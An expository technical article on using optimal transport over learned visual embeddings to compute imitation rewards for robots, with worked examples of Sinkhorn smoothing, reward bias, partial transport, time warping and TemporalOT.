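# Optimal transport rewards over learned visual embeddings for robot imitation

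## Rewarding a robot for resembling a video

An optimal transport reward is a score that lets a robot learn a task from video. An expert, human or robot, performs the task in front of a camera. The robot then practises, and a program compares the video of each attempt with the expert's, giving a higher reward the more closely they match. The program uses a neural network to turn each frame into a list of numbers. It then matches frames between the two videos using optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move material from one arrangement to another with the least effort. Since about 2020, researchers have tried such rewards on simulated walking bodies, simulated hands and real robot arms.

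*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which a robot arm must push two objects across a table into a goal region, and the user wants the objects to move together rather than one at a time. Suppose the robot has a single video of an expert doing this task, called the demonstration, but no formula for measuring how well it is doing.

The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. A rollout is one attempt at the task under that policy, represented here as a sequence of frames. The robot receives a number called a reward at each step, and reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Tian and colleagues could write the reward for this task by hand in their simulator, as the negative sum of the distance from the goal to the farther object and the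 distance between the objects. That formula needs the exact positions of both objects at every moment, which are available in a simulator but not directly from the images of a camera over a kitchen table.

Behaviour cloning avoids the need for a reward by using supervised learning to fit a policy to the expert's recorded actions, so that the robot does what the expert did in the same situation. But a video of a human hand contains no motor commands, and Berseth (2019) notes that this often rules out cloning when only images are available. Recording actions usually means steering the robot through the task. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, point out that some robots are too hard to steer smoothly, and that the demonstrator's possible actions may not match the learner's at all.

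Cloning is brittle even when the expert's actions are available. A small error takes the arm slightly off the expert's path, into a situation that the training data do not cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) reports results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies cloned from two expert trajectories scored 391, and those cloned from 32 scored 2,330, compared with 3,355 for the expert. Papagiannis and Li kept only one in every twenty steps of each trajectory, which is common practice in this literature and puts cloning at a disadvantage.

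Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstration and then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Because the policy practises, it runs into its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them, but this requires practice time on the robot. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that human video in general can replace recorded robot actions as supervision, but that the learning that follows may still need robot data or interaction. Optimal transport rewards belong to this family, but they don't require training a separate reward model, because a program can compute the reward directly from the demonstration once there is a distance between frames.

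### Frames as vectors

Scoring resemblance requires a distance between a rollout frame and a demonstration frame, and comparing pixels gives a poor one. Suppose a red block is ten centimetres from the expert's block position in one frame and thirty centimetres from it in another. If the block does not overlap the expert's position in either frame, roughly the same number of pixels differ in both cases, so the distance does not show which frame is closer to success. A lamp turned on behind the table would also change almost every pixel without affecting the task.

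An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, usually one much shorter than the list of pixels. The vector for a frame is called that frame's embedding. For their first experiments, Tian and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with a last layer that outputs 32 numbers per frame. Training on many images is meant to produce vectors that reflect the objects in a frame and their positions, so that similar situations get similar vectors even when the pixels differ.

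A common measure of how far apart two embeddings u and v lie is the cosine distance,

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Length plays no part: (1, 0) lies at distance 0.2 from (0.8, 0.6), and so does (5, 0). Some methods use the ordinary straight-line distance instead.

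A more familiar use of embeddings in robotics is as the input to a policy. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (2023), a large benchmark of vision networks, tests both uses and observes that a visual reward function requires more of the features than reinforcement learning or cloning does. An encoder can work well for a policy but badly for a reward. A policy network can learn to ignore entries of the vector that have nothing to do with the two objects, while a cosine distance counts every entry in proportion to its size, whether or not it is relevant.

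### One round of training

The robot attempts the task while the camera records, say, 100 frames. The encoder turns these frames and the 100 frames of the demonstration into vectors. The program then computes the distance between every robot frame and every demonstration frame, and stores the 10,000 results in a table called the cost matrix.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains the matching with an old picture from optimal transport. Each step of the robot's attempt is a pile of earth, each step of the expert's is a hole, and the piles together exactly fill the holes. A transport plan lists how much earth goes from each pile to each hole. The optimal plan minimizes the total of each amount moved times the distance it travels. A pile may be split among several holes, but no hole takes more than its share. A robot that reaches the goal at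 once and then sits still therefore cannot match all of its frames to the expert's last frame. Most of them have to be matched to earlier expert frames, which are farther away.

Each robot frame's reward is the negative of the cost of moving its pile. These rewards add up to the negative of the total matching cost, so a policy that earns more reward produces a video closer to the expert's by this measure. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the scored frames, the robot tries again, and the program matches the new rollout from scratch. Chang and colleagues, who use state vectors instead of images, write the whole loop in six lines of pseudocode.

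The transport plan depends on all of the rollout's frames together, so the exact reward can be computed only after the rollout ends. For the same reason, identical frames can earn different rewards in different rollouts, and Papagiannis and Li warn that this can make the reward hard to maximise.

Most visual rewards are simpler. They encode the current image and a goal and use the distance between them, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026). XIRL, for example, which *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* reviews, rewards closeness to the embedding of the finished task. But a goal image can't show whether the arm pushed the two objects at the same time or one after the other, because the final frame looks the same either way. A score based on the whole video at least includes the intermediate frames, which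 do differ.

### Matching or a discriminator

The main alternative is adversarial imitation. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The approach worked well on simulated bodies with known states, but learning from images was harder. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) still listed robust adversarial imitation from pixels, for tasks such as robotic manipulation, as an open challenge.

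Part of the difficulty comes early in training, when the robot's behaviour has almost nothing in common with the expert's. The discriminator can then separate the two perfectly, so every robot frame gets about the same score and a slightly better attempt earns no extra reward. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a simple case in which all of the robot's behaviour is at a point x and all of the expert's is at a different point y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two probability distributions differ and closely related to the one behind GAIL, is infinite however close x is to y. The transport cost is the distance from x to y, so it shrinks as the robot approaches.

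The discriminator also keeps learning while the policy does, so the reward for the same behaviour can change during training. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) chose transport largely for this reason in *Watch and Match*, which combines transport rewards with behaviour cloning. *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning* argues that a network trained only to separate expert from learner will not necessarily learn a space in which distances between behaviours are meaningful.

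Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, deliberately tested the far-apart case by training a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, with every episode starting from the robot's default pose, far from anything in the walking demonstration. A reward derived from transport still produced forward walking, but at 0.338 metres per second, compared with 0.727 when episodes began from states in the demonstration. The reward was more elaborate than the one above, because a network learned it along paths from the robot's behaviour to the expert's. The experiment used one training seed.

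It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from transport itself. In *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, Dong, Omori and Ross (2025) replaced the transport plan with the distance to the nearest expert state. This simpler rule often did as well when the learner trained on a fixed dataset. When it learned by practice, accounting for the order of events mattered more than the choice between the two rules. The evidence against discriminators may therefore mostly support distance-based rewards in general, of which transport is one good example.

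### From hand-made features to pixels

Learning by resemblance goes back at least to the inverse reinforcement learning of the 2000s, which looked for a policy whose features matched the expert's. Engineers chose those features by hand, from quantities such as the position of an object. Dadashi and colleagues instead matched whole distributions of states and actions. They measured the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which in their version is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. To compute a reward during the rollout, they used an approximate transport plan that matches each new step to the nearest expert steps with unmatched weight. With one demonstration, a simulated humanoid learned to run and averaged over 7,000 points. Others had counted the task as solved at 5,000, a score that corresponds to standing. The distance divided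 each coordinate by its spread in the expert data, and without this scaling performance dropped significantly in every environment except Hopper. Papagiannis and Li computed the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly solves a slightly smoothed version of the problem. They took cosine distances in a feature space learned by a network that pushed expert and learner as far apart as it could. When they used a fixed cosine distance on the raw state-action vectors instead, the Hopper score with eight demonstrations fell from 3,335 to 521. Chang and colleagues, however, later reached 98 per cent of the expert's score on Hopper with one demonstration, no actions and no learned features. They compared pairs of consecutive states and reused old rollouts in training. So for short state vectors a hand-picked distance can be enough, given the right learning algorithm.

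Images have no meaningful coordinates to pick. Dadashi and colleagues made a first attempt with a simulated hand that had to open a door, using only the frames of 25 human demonstrations. The door's location changed every episode. They trained an encoder on those same videos by temporal cycle-consistency, which learns to align frames from the same stage of a task across videos, and within 1.5 million steps of practice the hand opened the door consistently. *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control* (Cohen, Amos and colleagues, 2021) then focused on imitation from images without actions. Its recipes based on adversarial learning and on optimal transport both reached expert-level performance on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, so a discriminator can work on pixels, at least in simulation. When an encoder is trained alongside the policy,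 the distances change as the encoder does. To make the reward steadier, Haldar and colleagues followed Cohen and colleagues in measuring distances with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

The central question for these rewards is what the distance between two embeddings measures, since even a steady distance may measure the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two fixed sets of points, where changing the cost of moving between them changes the optimal plan and therefore what counts as a good match. In the task with the two objects, an embedding that mostly reflects the position of the arm would give nearly full reward to a robot that sweeps its arm along the expert's path without touching either object. An embedding that mostly reflects the colour of the table would give all attempts about the same reward. Tian and colleagues ask which features the learner should match.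 Optimal transport cannot answer this because it uses whatever distances the encoder supplies.

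## Computing the reward from two sequences of embeddings

The encoder turns the robot's rollout into embeddings x_1, …, x_T and the expert's demonstration into embeddings y_1, …, y_L. Each entry C_tj of the T × L cost matrix C is the distance from x_t to y_j. These distances are meaningful only if the encoder places both videos in a common space. If it doesn't, as can happen when the expert and the robot have different bodies, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance can be used instead, since it compares the distances between frames of one video with the distances between frames of the other.

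Here is an example small enough to solve by hand, with three frames in each video:

| Cost | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 | Expert frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot frame 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In this good attempt, the robot's first frame coincides with the expert's first, and its other two frames are each 0.1 away from their counterparts.

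### The transport problem

Each robot frame carries a weight of 1/T and each expert frame a weight of 1/L, so both videos have a total weight of 1. A transport plan μ is a table of the same shape as C. Its entry μ_tj, which cannot be negative, is the amount of weight that moves from robot frame t to expert frame j. The plan must satisfy two sets of marginal constraints:

Σ_j μ_tj = 1/T for every robot frame t,

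Σ_t μ_tj = 1/L for every expert frame j.

*ARMADA* (2025), which uses transport plans to detect failures rather than to compute rewards, gives the same constraints for videos of different lengths. If the rollout has five frames and the demonstration has four, each row of the plan sums to 0.20 and each column to 0.25, so some robot frames must split their weight. Equal frame weights also give longer phases of the task more total weight. If the expert waits for a third of the video, the waiting frames hold a third of the weight.

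The optimal plan minimises the transport cost, Σ_t Σ_j C_tj μ_tj, subject to these constraints. When the two videos have the same number of frames, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so the example only requires comparing the six ways of pairing three frames with three. Pairing each frame with its counterpart gives a total distance of 0.2, the next best pairing gives 0.8, and the worst gives 1.8. The optimal plan therefore has 1/3 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and the transport cost is 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

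The reward of robot frame t is its own share of that cost, with a minus sign:

r_t = −Σ_j C_tj μ_tj.

In the example the three rewards are 0, −0.033 and −0.033. Adding the formula up over all robot frames gives

Σ_t r_t = −Σ_t Σ_j C_tj μ_tj,

which is minus the transport cost, here −0.067. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, however, so the total that a policy maximises in practice matches this sum only approximately.

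The column constraints make the robot go through the whole task. Suppose the robot freezes in the pose of its second frame, so that all three rows of C are (0.3, 0.1, 0.5). Each expert frame must receive a third of the weight, so the cost is 0.3 under any plan. Without the column constraints, all three robot frames could be matched to expert frame 2, and the cost would drop to 0.1, not much worse than the good attempt's 0.067.

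When the expert sequence has only one frame, the constraints allow only one transport plan, so there is nothing to optimise. *See to Touch* (Guzey, Dai et al., 2023) trained a real four-fingered robot hand by matching the last ten frames of each attempt to the last frame of one human demonstration. The cost matrix has one column, and every entry of the plan is 1/10. The reward is therefore the negative distance to the demonstration's last frame, divided by ten.

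### The entropic term and the Sinkhorn algorithm

The transport problem is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly but slowly. According to Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, the running time for d points on each side grows at least as fast as d³ log d, and a few hundred points could take more than a few seconds. Robot training needs a new plan after every rollout, and some of the simulated episodes that Haldar and colleagues used last 1,000 steps. Cuturi's remedy was to add an entropic term to the problem, which becomes

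minimise Σ_t Σ_j C_tj μ_tj − ε H(μ), where H(μ) = −Σ_t Σ_j μ_tj log μ_tj.

The entropy H is larger when the plan spreads its weight over more entries, and ε sets how much entropy counts in the objective. In the example, the diagonal plan has entropy log 3, or 1.10. A plan with 1/9 in every entry has entropy log 9, or 2.20, the highest possible value. The new optimum lies between these two plans, with a more even spread than the diagonal plan but a somewhat higher transport cost.

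Cuturi showed that the solution is unique and always has the form

μ_tj = u_t · exp(−C_tj/ε) · v_j,

with one positive factor u_t for each row and one v_j for each column. The exponential is close to 1 for pairs that are near each other and close to 0 for pairs that are far apart relative to ε. The remaining task is to find factors that satisfy the constraints. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every v_j equal to 1 and repeats two updates:

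u_t ← (1/T) / Σ_j exp(−C_tj/ε) v_j,

v_j ← (1/L) / Σ_t exp(−C_tj/ε) u_t.

The first update corrects all the row sums. The second corrects the column sums but slightly changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both updates. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes this as renormalising the rows and columns in turn until both match their targets. Each round needs only multiplications and sums over the table, which suits graphics processors.

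Take ε = 0.4 in the example. The first row of exponentials is 1, 0.37 and 0.11. After the first row update, the columns sum to 0.366, 0.332 and 0.302 instead of 0.333. One round later they sum to 0.343, 0.335 and 0.322, and each further round cuts the error to about a third. The algorithm converges to this plan:

| Plan for ε = 0.4 | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 | Expert frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
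| Robot frame 1 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.073 |
| Robot frame 3 | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.230 |

The diagonal entries are still the largest, but more than a third of the weight now goes elsewhere. The reward formula stays the same, with the smoothed plan in place of the exact one. The rewards for several values of ε are:

| ε | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
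| Exact plan | 0 | −0.033 | −0.033 | −0.067 |
| 0.04 | 0.000 | −0.033 | −0.033 | −0.067 |
| 0.4 | −0.063 | −0.081 | −0.083 | −0.227 |
| Very large | −0.144 | −0.100 | −0.156 | −0.400 |

With very large ε, every entry of the plan is 1/9, so the plan no longer shows which robot frame corresponds to which expert frame. Each reward depends only on the frame's average distance to the whole demonstration. The first frame, which matches the expert's exactly, now gets a lower reward than the second, which gets the highest because it lies in the middle of the demonstration. The frozen robot's total is still −0.3, which is now higher than the good attempt's −0.4, so a policy trained on this reward could learn to stand still.

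As ε shrinks towards zero, the smoothed plan approaches an exact optimum. Peyré (2025) explains in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that if there are several optima, the plan approaches the most evenly spread one. This is useful when the robot pauses and produces several identical frames. An exact solver may match one of them to a near expert frame and another to a distant one, which gives them different rewards. The Sinkhorn plan matches identical frames in the same way, so they earn the same reward.

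### Choosing ε

Only the ratio of the costs to ε affects the plan. If an encoder's distances are ten times smaller, the same ε smooths the plan ten times as strongly. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend setting ε on the scale of typical costs, for example from the median of the cost matrix.

A tenth of the median cost is a reasonable starting point for ε. Cuturi tried four settings for classifying handwritten digits, and the one that was most often best corresponds to an ε of one ninth of the median cost. Zou and colleagues set ε to a tenth of the median for their walking humanoid and recomputed it for every batch of robot data. In the three-frame example, the median cost is 0.4, so ε would be 0.04, and the table shows that the rewards at that value agree with the exact ones to three decimal places. Neither Cuturi nor Zou and colleagues tested this starting point on rewards computed from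 images.

The number of Sinkhorn rounds depends on how large the costs are relative to ε, and *Low-Rank Sinkhorn Factorization* (2021) notes that convergence gets worse as ε shrinks. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains that a larger ε speeds up the computation because it makes the plan less concentrated. A very small ε can also cause rounding problems. With ε = 0.001, a cost of 0.9 becomes exp(−900), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms of the factors avoids this, and Zhu and colleagues describe it as the standard fix.

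The dependence on ε also makes it harder to judge an encoder from its transport plans. Tian and colleagues plot plans as heat maps and interpret a bright diagonal as a sign that two videos align in the embedding space, and a uniform plan as a sign that they cannot be aligned. But a plan can also be uniform because ε is too large relative to the distances the encoder produces. A background shared by all frames can cause this by shrinking the cosine distances. Plans from different encoders are therefore comparable only if ε is scaled to each encoder's distances.

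### The bias from smoothing

The smoothed plan cannot have a lower transport cost than the exact plan, which is optimal by definition. In Cuturi's experiments with digits, the smoothed cost stayed about 10 per cent above the exact one even with weak smoothing. This excess differs between rollouts, so it can change which rollout scores higher, whereas a constant excess would not harm learning.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, the expert's two frames are at 0 and 1, the cost is the squared difference, and ε is 1. A rollout that copies the demonstration perfectly has a transport cost of 0.27, because the smoothed plan sends some weight to the wrong frames. A rollout that stays at 0.5 throughout has a cost of 0.25, so it earns more total reward than the perfect copy.

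Zou and colleagues describe a related problem in walking. A simple transport reward averages the expert motions matched to the robot's current motion and rewards closeness to that average. If the matches come from different phases of the stride, the average can have weaker joint movement than the individual expert motions.

The Sinkhorn divergence corrects the bias by subtracting the cost of matching each video to itself:

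S_ε(A, B) = W_ε(A, B) − ½ W_ε(A, A) − ½ W_ε(B, B).

Here W_ε is the minimum of the smoothed problem, including the entropic term, with a constant added so that the term is zero for a uniform plan. In the two-frame example, W_ε is 0.38 between the demonstration and a perfect copy, and between either video and itself. The corrected value for the copy is therefore 0.38 − 0.19 − 0.19 = 0. For the rollout that stays at 0.5, whose W_ε with itself is zero, the corrected value is 0.25 − 0 − 0.19 = 0.06, so the perfect copy now scores better than the rollout.

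The demonstration's self-cost is the same for every rollout, so of the two self-costs, only the robot's affects which rollout scores higher. It raises the reward of rollouts whose frame embeddings are spread out, which offsets the advantage of staying near the middle of the demonstration's embeddings.

The divergence is a single number for a whole rollout, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Zou and colleagues scored each short stretch of robot motion by matching the robot's data to the expert's, then subtracted a similar score from matching the robot's data to itself. Most methods omit this correction. Zhu and colleagues note that uncorrected smoothing is widespread, and Haldar and colleagues and Tian and colleagues use rewards without the correction. Omitting it makes little difference when ε is small. In the three-frame example with ε = 0.04, smoothing raises the transport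 cost by about 0.0001.

### Rescaling the reward

Each of the T robot frames has weight 1/T, so rewards shrink as rollouts get longer. With 100 frames and cosine distances of at most 2, every reward lies between −0.02 and 0. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant makes them easier to learn from without changing which policy is best. Haldar and colleagues used a scale factor of 10.

Other methods transform the rewards with a nonlinear function. Optimal Transport Reward labelling, which Zhu and colleagues review, replaces r_t with 5 exp(T r_t). The factor T cancels the weight 1/T, so the result does not depend on the rollout's length. In the example, the rewards become 5, 4.52 and 4.52.

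A curve can change which rollout is best, however. Suppose one rollout has two frames at distances 0 and 1 from their matches, and another has both frames at distance 0.45. The second has the smaller total distance, 0.9 against 1, but after the exponential the first scores higher, with 5 + 1.84 = 6.84 against 3.19 + 3.19 = 6.38. The exponential gives a higher reward to a rollout that matches perfectly in half its frames than to one that is moderately close throughout.

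*FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the curves it tested, which keep the ranking of individual frames but not necessarily the ranking of whole policies. In its experiments, which train simulated walking bodies from state vectors, the better curve depended on the cost. An exponential curve gave higher average scores than a logarithmic one on three of four tasks with straight-line distances, but the logarithmic curve did better on all four with cosine distances.

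### Several demonstrations

Pooling the frames of several demonstrations into one large set can lower the reward of a robot that imitates one of them well. If one expert goes round an obstacle on the left and another goes round it on the right, a robot that goes left would still have to send half of its weight to the frames of the expert who went right.

Tian and colleagues instead solve a transport problem for each of ten demonstrations and compute the reward from the one with the lowest transport cost. The robot can then follow one way of doing the task. But a small change in behaviour can change which demonstration is chosen, and with it all the rewards at once.

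FOCUS matches a short window of the robot's motion to several segments sampled from expert recordings, then averages the segments' transport costs, giving more weight to those with lower costs. The weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ/β), where ℓ is a segment's transport cost and β is 0.5. Two segments with costs of 0.2 and 0.9 get weights of about 80 and 20 per cent.

Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested whether the lowest transport cost identifies a suitable expert segment. They started with segments half a stride out of step with the motion to be matched, then added seven random alternatives. The segment with the lowest cost was then at a compatible point in the stride in 46 to 72 per cent of cases, and the average timing error fell by a factor of three to five. They warn that the method can under-represent rare phases of a movement or favour fragmentary matches. The tests covered only repetitive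 walking and running, where a random segment has a good chance of being useful.

### Rewards that depend on the whole rollout

The column constraints fix the total weight each expert frame receives, so how much one robot frame can send to it depends on how much the others send. Haldar and colleagues therefore wait until the episode ends, compute all its rewards together and only then store it for training.

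The same constraints explain how one image can earn different rewards in different rollouts. Suppose the robot repeats its first two frames from the example but doesn't finish the task. Its third frame now coincides with the expert's second frame instead of lying near the expert's third:

| Cost | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 | Expert frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
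| Robot frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot frame 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The lowest-cost pairing now matches robot frame 3 to expert frame 2, at a cost of 0, and robot frame 2 to expert frame 3, at a cost of 0.5. The rewards are 0, −0.167 and 0. Robot frame 2 is the same image as before, but its reward has dropped from −0.033 to −0.167 because of what the robot did afterwards. Robot frame 3, where the robot failed to make progress, gets the highest possible reward.

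The total fell from −0.067 to −0.167, so the reward still reflects that the second attempt was worse, but it misidentifies when the attempt went wrong. This matters because reinforcement learning algorithms commonly learn to predict future reward from the robot's current situation, and here the situation alone does not determine the reward. Cândido Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method and treat the learned prediction as an approximation.

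### When the cost is a Wasserstein distance

Papers on these rewards often call the transport cost a Wasserstein distance. Strictly, the term applies only when the cost between two points has the form d(x, y)^p, where p is at least 1 and d is a metric. A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The p-Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the minimum transport cost, computed without smoothing. With straight-line distances and the exact plan, the transport cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings.

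Cosine distance is not a metric. It ignores length, so two different vectors can be at distance 0. It also violates the triangle inequality. Two vectors at right angles are at distance 1, but each is only 0.29 from the vector halfway between them, so the two shorter distances add up to only 0.59. Haldar and colleagues call their smoothed transport cost with cosine distances an entropic Wasserstein distance, but Zhu and colleagues use the name only for costs that are powers of a true metric.

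If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so the exact transport cost is half the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance between the scaled embeddings.

Smoothing also prevents the result from being a true metric, whichever underlying cost is used. Cuturi showed that a closely related form of the smoothed cost, which limits the entropy directly, remains symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality if the underlying cost is a metric. But with enough smoothing, the distance from a set of points to itself is no longer zero. The Sinkhorn divergence makes this distance zero again but is not a metric either. The reward still works, since the formula for r_t needs only a cost matrix and a plan, but the meaning of a perfect score is affected. Even a true Wasserstein distance of zero shows only that the two videos have the same embeddings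 in the same proportions, not that they have the same images or that the events happened in the same order.

### Leaving frames unmatched

So far, every frame in both videos has had to be matched. That is too strict if the demonstration contains something the robot should not copy, such as the expert pausing to scratch an itch. Two variants relax the constraints.

Partial transport moves only a chosen weight m, which is at most 1. The plan's rows may sum to less than 1/T and its columns to less than 1/L, as long as all its entries sum to m. The plan then matches the closest embeddings and leaves the rest unmatched.

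Unbalanced transport does not fix the amount in advance. It charges for departures from the marginal constraints instead:

minimise Σ_t Σ_j C_tj μ_tj + λ₁ KL(a, 1/T) + λ₂ KL(b, 1/L).

Here a is the list of row sums and b is the list of column sums. KL is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for weights that need not add up to 1. For row sums a_t and targets p_t, it equals Σ_t (a_t log(a_t/p_t) − a_t + p_t), which is zero only when a_t = p_t for every t. λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for leaving weight unmatched in the rollout and the demonstration, respectively. As both grow without limit, the problem becomes ordinary optimal transport.

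Either variant can ignore the wrong frames. In the unfinished attempt above, partial transport with m = 2/3 can match robot frame 1 to expert frame 1 and robot frame 3 to expert frame 2, both at zero transport cost. This leaves out the expert's final frame, which shows the finished task, so the failed attempt gets a perfect score. An unmatched robot frame also has a row of zeros in the plan, so the reward formula gives it 0, the highest possible reward. A method that uses partial transport for rewards therefore needs a separate penalty for unmatched frames. Otherwise, the robot can increase its reward by producing frames that resemble nothing in the demonstration.

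## Order and timing: other rules for matching frames

Ordinary optimal transport matches every frame of both videos, but it can match them in any order. Suppose the robot performs the good attempt from the three-frame example backwards, starting where it should finish. The rows of the cost matrix change places:

| Cost | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 | Expert frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
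| Robot frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot frame 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The lowest-cost pairing now matches robot frame 1 to expert frame 3 and robot frame 3 to expert frame 1. The rewards are −0.033, −0.033 and 0, which total −0.067, the same as for the attempt in the right order. Smoothing does not change this, because reordering the rows of the cost matrix only reorders the rows of the plan. If the video shows an expert putting a cup into a cupboard, a robot that takes the cup out along the same path gets the same total reward.

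*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even shorter example. The expert waits in position A and then moves to position B, so its frames are A, A, B. A robot that moves to B and comes back produces A, B, A and gets a perfect score, although it ends in the wrong place.

Discounting can break the tie, but only by accident. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, and the forward attempt scores −0.057 against −0.063 for the backward one. The forward attempt scores higher because its one exact match comes first. If that match came last, the backward attempt would score higher.

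According to Zhu and colleagues, order has to enter through the items being matched, the cost, or limits on which plans are allowed. Chang and colleagues changed the items by comparing pairs of consecutive states, since "A then B" is a different pair from "B then A". The methods below mostly change the cost or the allowed plans, and some drop the transport plan altogether.

### Dynamic time warping

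Dynamic time warping comes from research on speech recognition in the 1970s, where the same word can be spoken quickly or slowly. It aligns the first frames of the two videos with each other, and the last frames with each other. In between, the alignment can advance in both videos or hold one still while the other advances, but it can never go back. The cheapest alignment comes from filling in a table from the top left corner:

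D_tj = C_tj + min(D_(t−1)j, D_t(j−1), D_(t−1)(j−1)).

Here D_tj is the lowest total cost of aligning the first t robot frames with the first j expert frames. A robot frame's reward is minus the cost of the pairs it belongs to. Each pair has weight 1 rather than 1/3, so in the example the forward attempt scores −0.2 and the backward attempt scores −1.8.

The rule tolerates differences in speed because any number of robot frames can share one expert frame. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) shows that this also lets a robot stall. Suppose a rollout has ten frames. The robot matches the expert's first frame exactly, moves to the expert's second frame and stays there. Only its last frame has to match the end of the demonstration, which adds 0.5 to the total distance, so it scores −0.5. Another robot finishes the task, but nine of its ten frames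 are 0.1 away from the nearest expert frame, so it scores at best −0.9, lower than the robot that stalled.

Plain transport would penalise the stall because each expert frame can take only a third of the weight, so more than half the weight of the stalled frames would have to go to the expert's first and last frames. Time warping matches frames in order but drops this limit. In one of Huey and colleagues' tests, a robot arm trained with time warping to pull a lever got stuck in this way at an intermediate step.

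### TemporalOT: a transport plan near the diagonal

TemporalOT, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, keeps the transport plan and its limits but makes two changes. The first is to the cost. Instead of comparing single frames, it compares short stretches of video:

ĉ_tj = (1/k) Σ_h C_(t+h)(j+h), with h running from 0 to k − 1.

With k = 2, the cost of matching the forward attempt's middle frame to the expert's middle frame is still 0.1, because the next frames are also 0.1 apart. In the backward attempt, the next frames are 0.9 apart, so the cost rises to 0.5. Fu and colleagues used k = 3.

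The second change is a mask that allows robot frame t to match only expert frames from t − m to t + m. The Sinkhorn algorithm applies the mask by replacing exp(−C_tj/ε) with zero for every forbidden pair, then rescaling rows and columns as usual. With m = 1 and the original costs, the forward attempt's total stays at −0.067, while the backward attempt's drops to −0.567. The experiments used m = 10 for videos of roughly a hundred frames.

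Fu and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its reward came only from two expert videos, and the goal moved between episodes. The embeddings came from a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with fixed weights. After a million training steps, TemporalOT solved 61.1 per cent of test episodes on average, compared with 35.5 per cent for plain transport with the same discount factor of 0.9, 20.8 per cent for a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and 5.2 per cent for an adversarial method. Both the mask and the longer comparison contributed, the mask more for opening a door and the longer comparison more for picking up a stick and pushing a bottle with it.

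The mask assumes that the robot and the expert work at about the same pace. If the expert waits for the first 80 of 100 frames before reaching for the door, then with m = 10 the robot's first 70 frames can match only waiting frames, and a robot that starts earlier loses reward. A demonstration that is too fast also causes problems. When Fu and colleagues sped up the demonstration by dropping frames, success on one task fell from 94 per cent at normal speed to 92 at double speed, 77 at triple and 44 at quadruple. Some of the decline may come from the information lost with those frames rather than from the mask.

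Fu and colleagues tried a mask that follows the robot, centring the window on the closest expert frame up to the current time step instead of on the diagonal. This did slightly better than the fixed mask, but it still doesn't let the robot get ahead of the expert by more than the window's width.

### Discount scheduling: early steps first

Automatic discount scheduling changes how much future rewards count, without changing how frames are matched. A reward 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 12 per cent with a factor of 0.9. The method starts with a low factor so that the robot learns the first part of the task without being distracted by rewards from later frames. A progress tracker compares the robot's attempts with the demonstration, and the factor rises as the robot masters more of the task.

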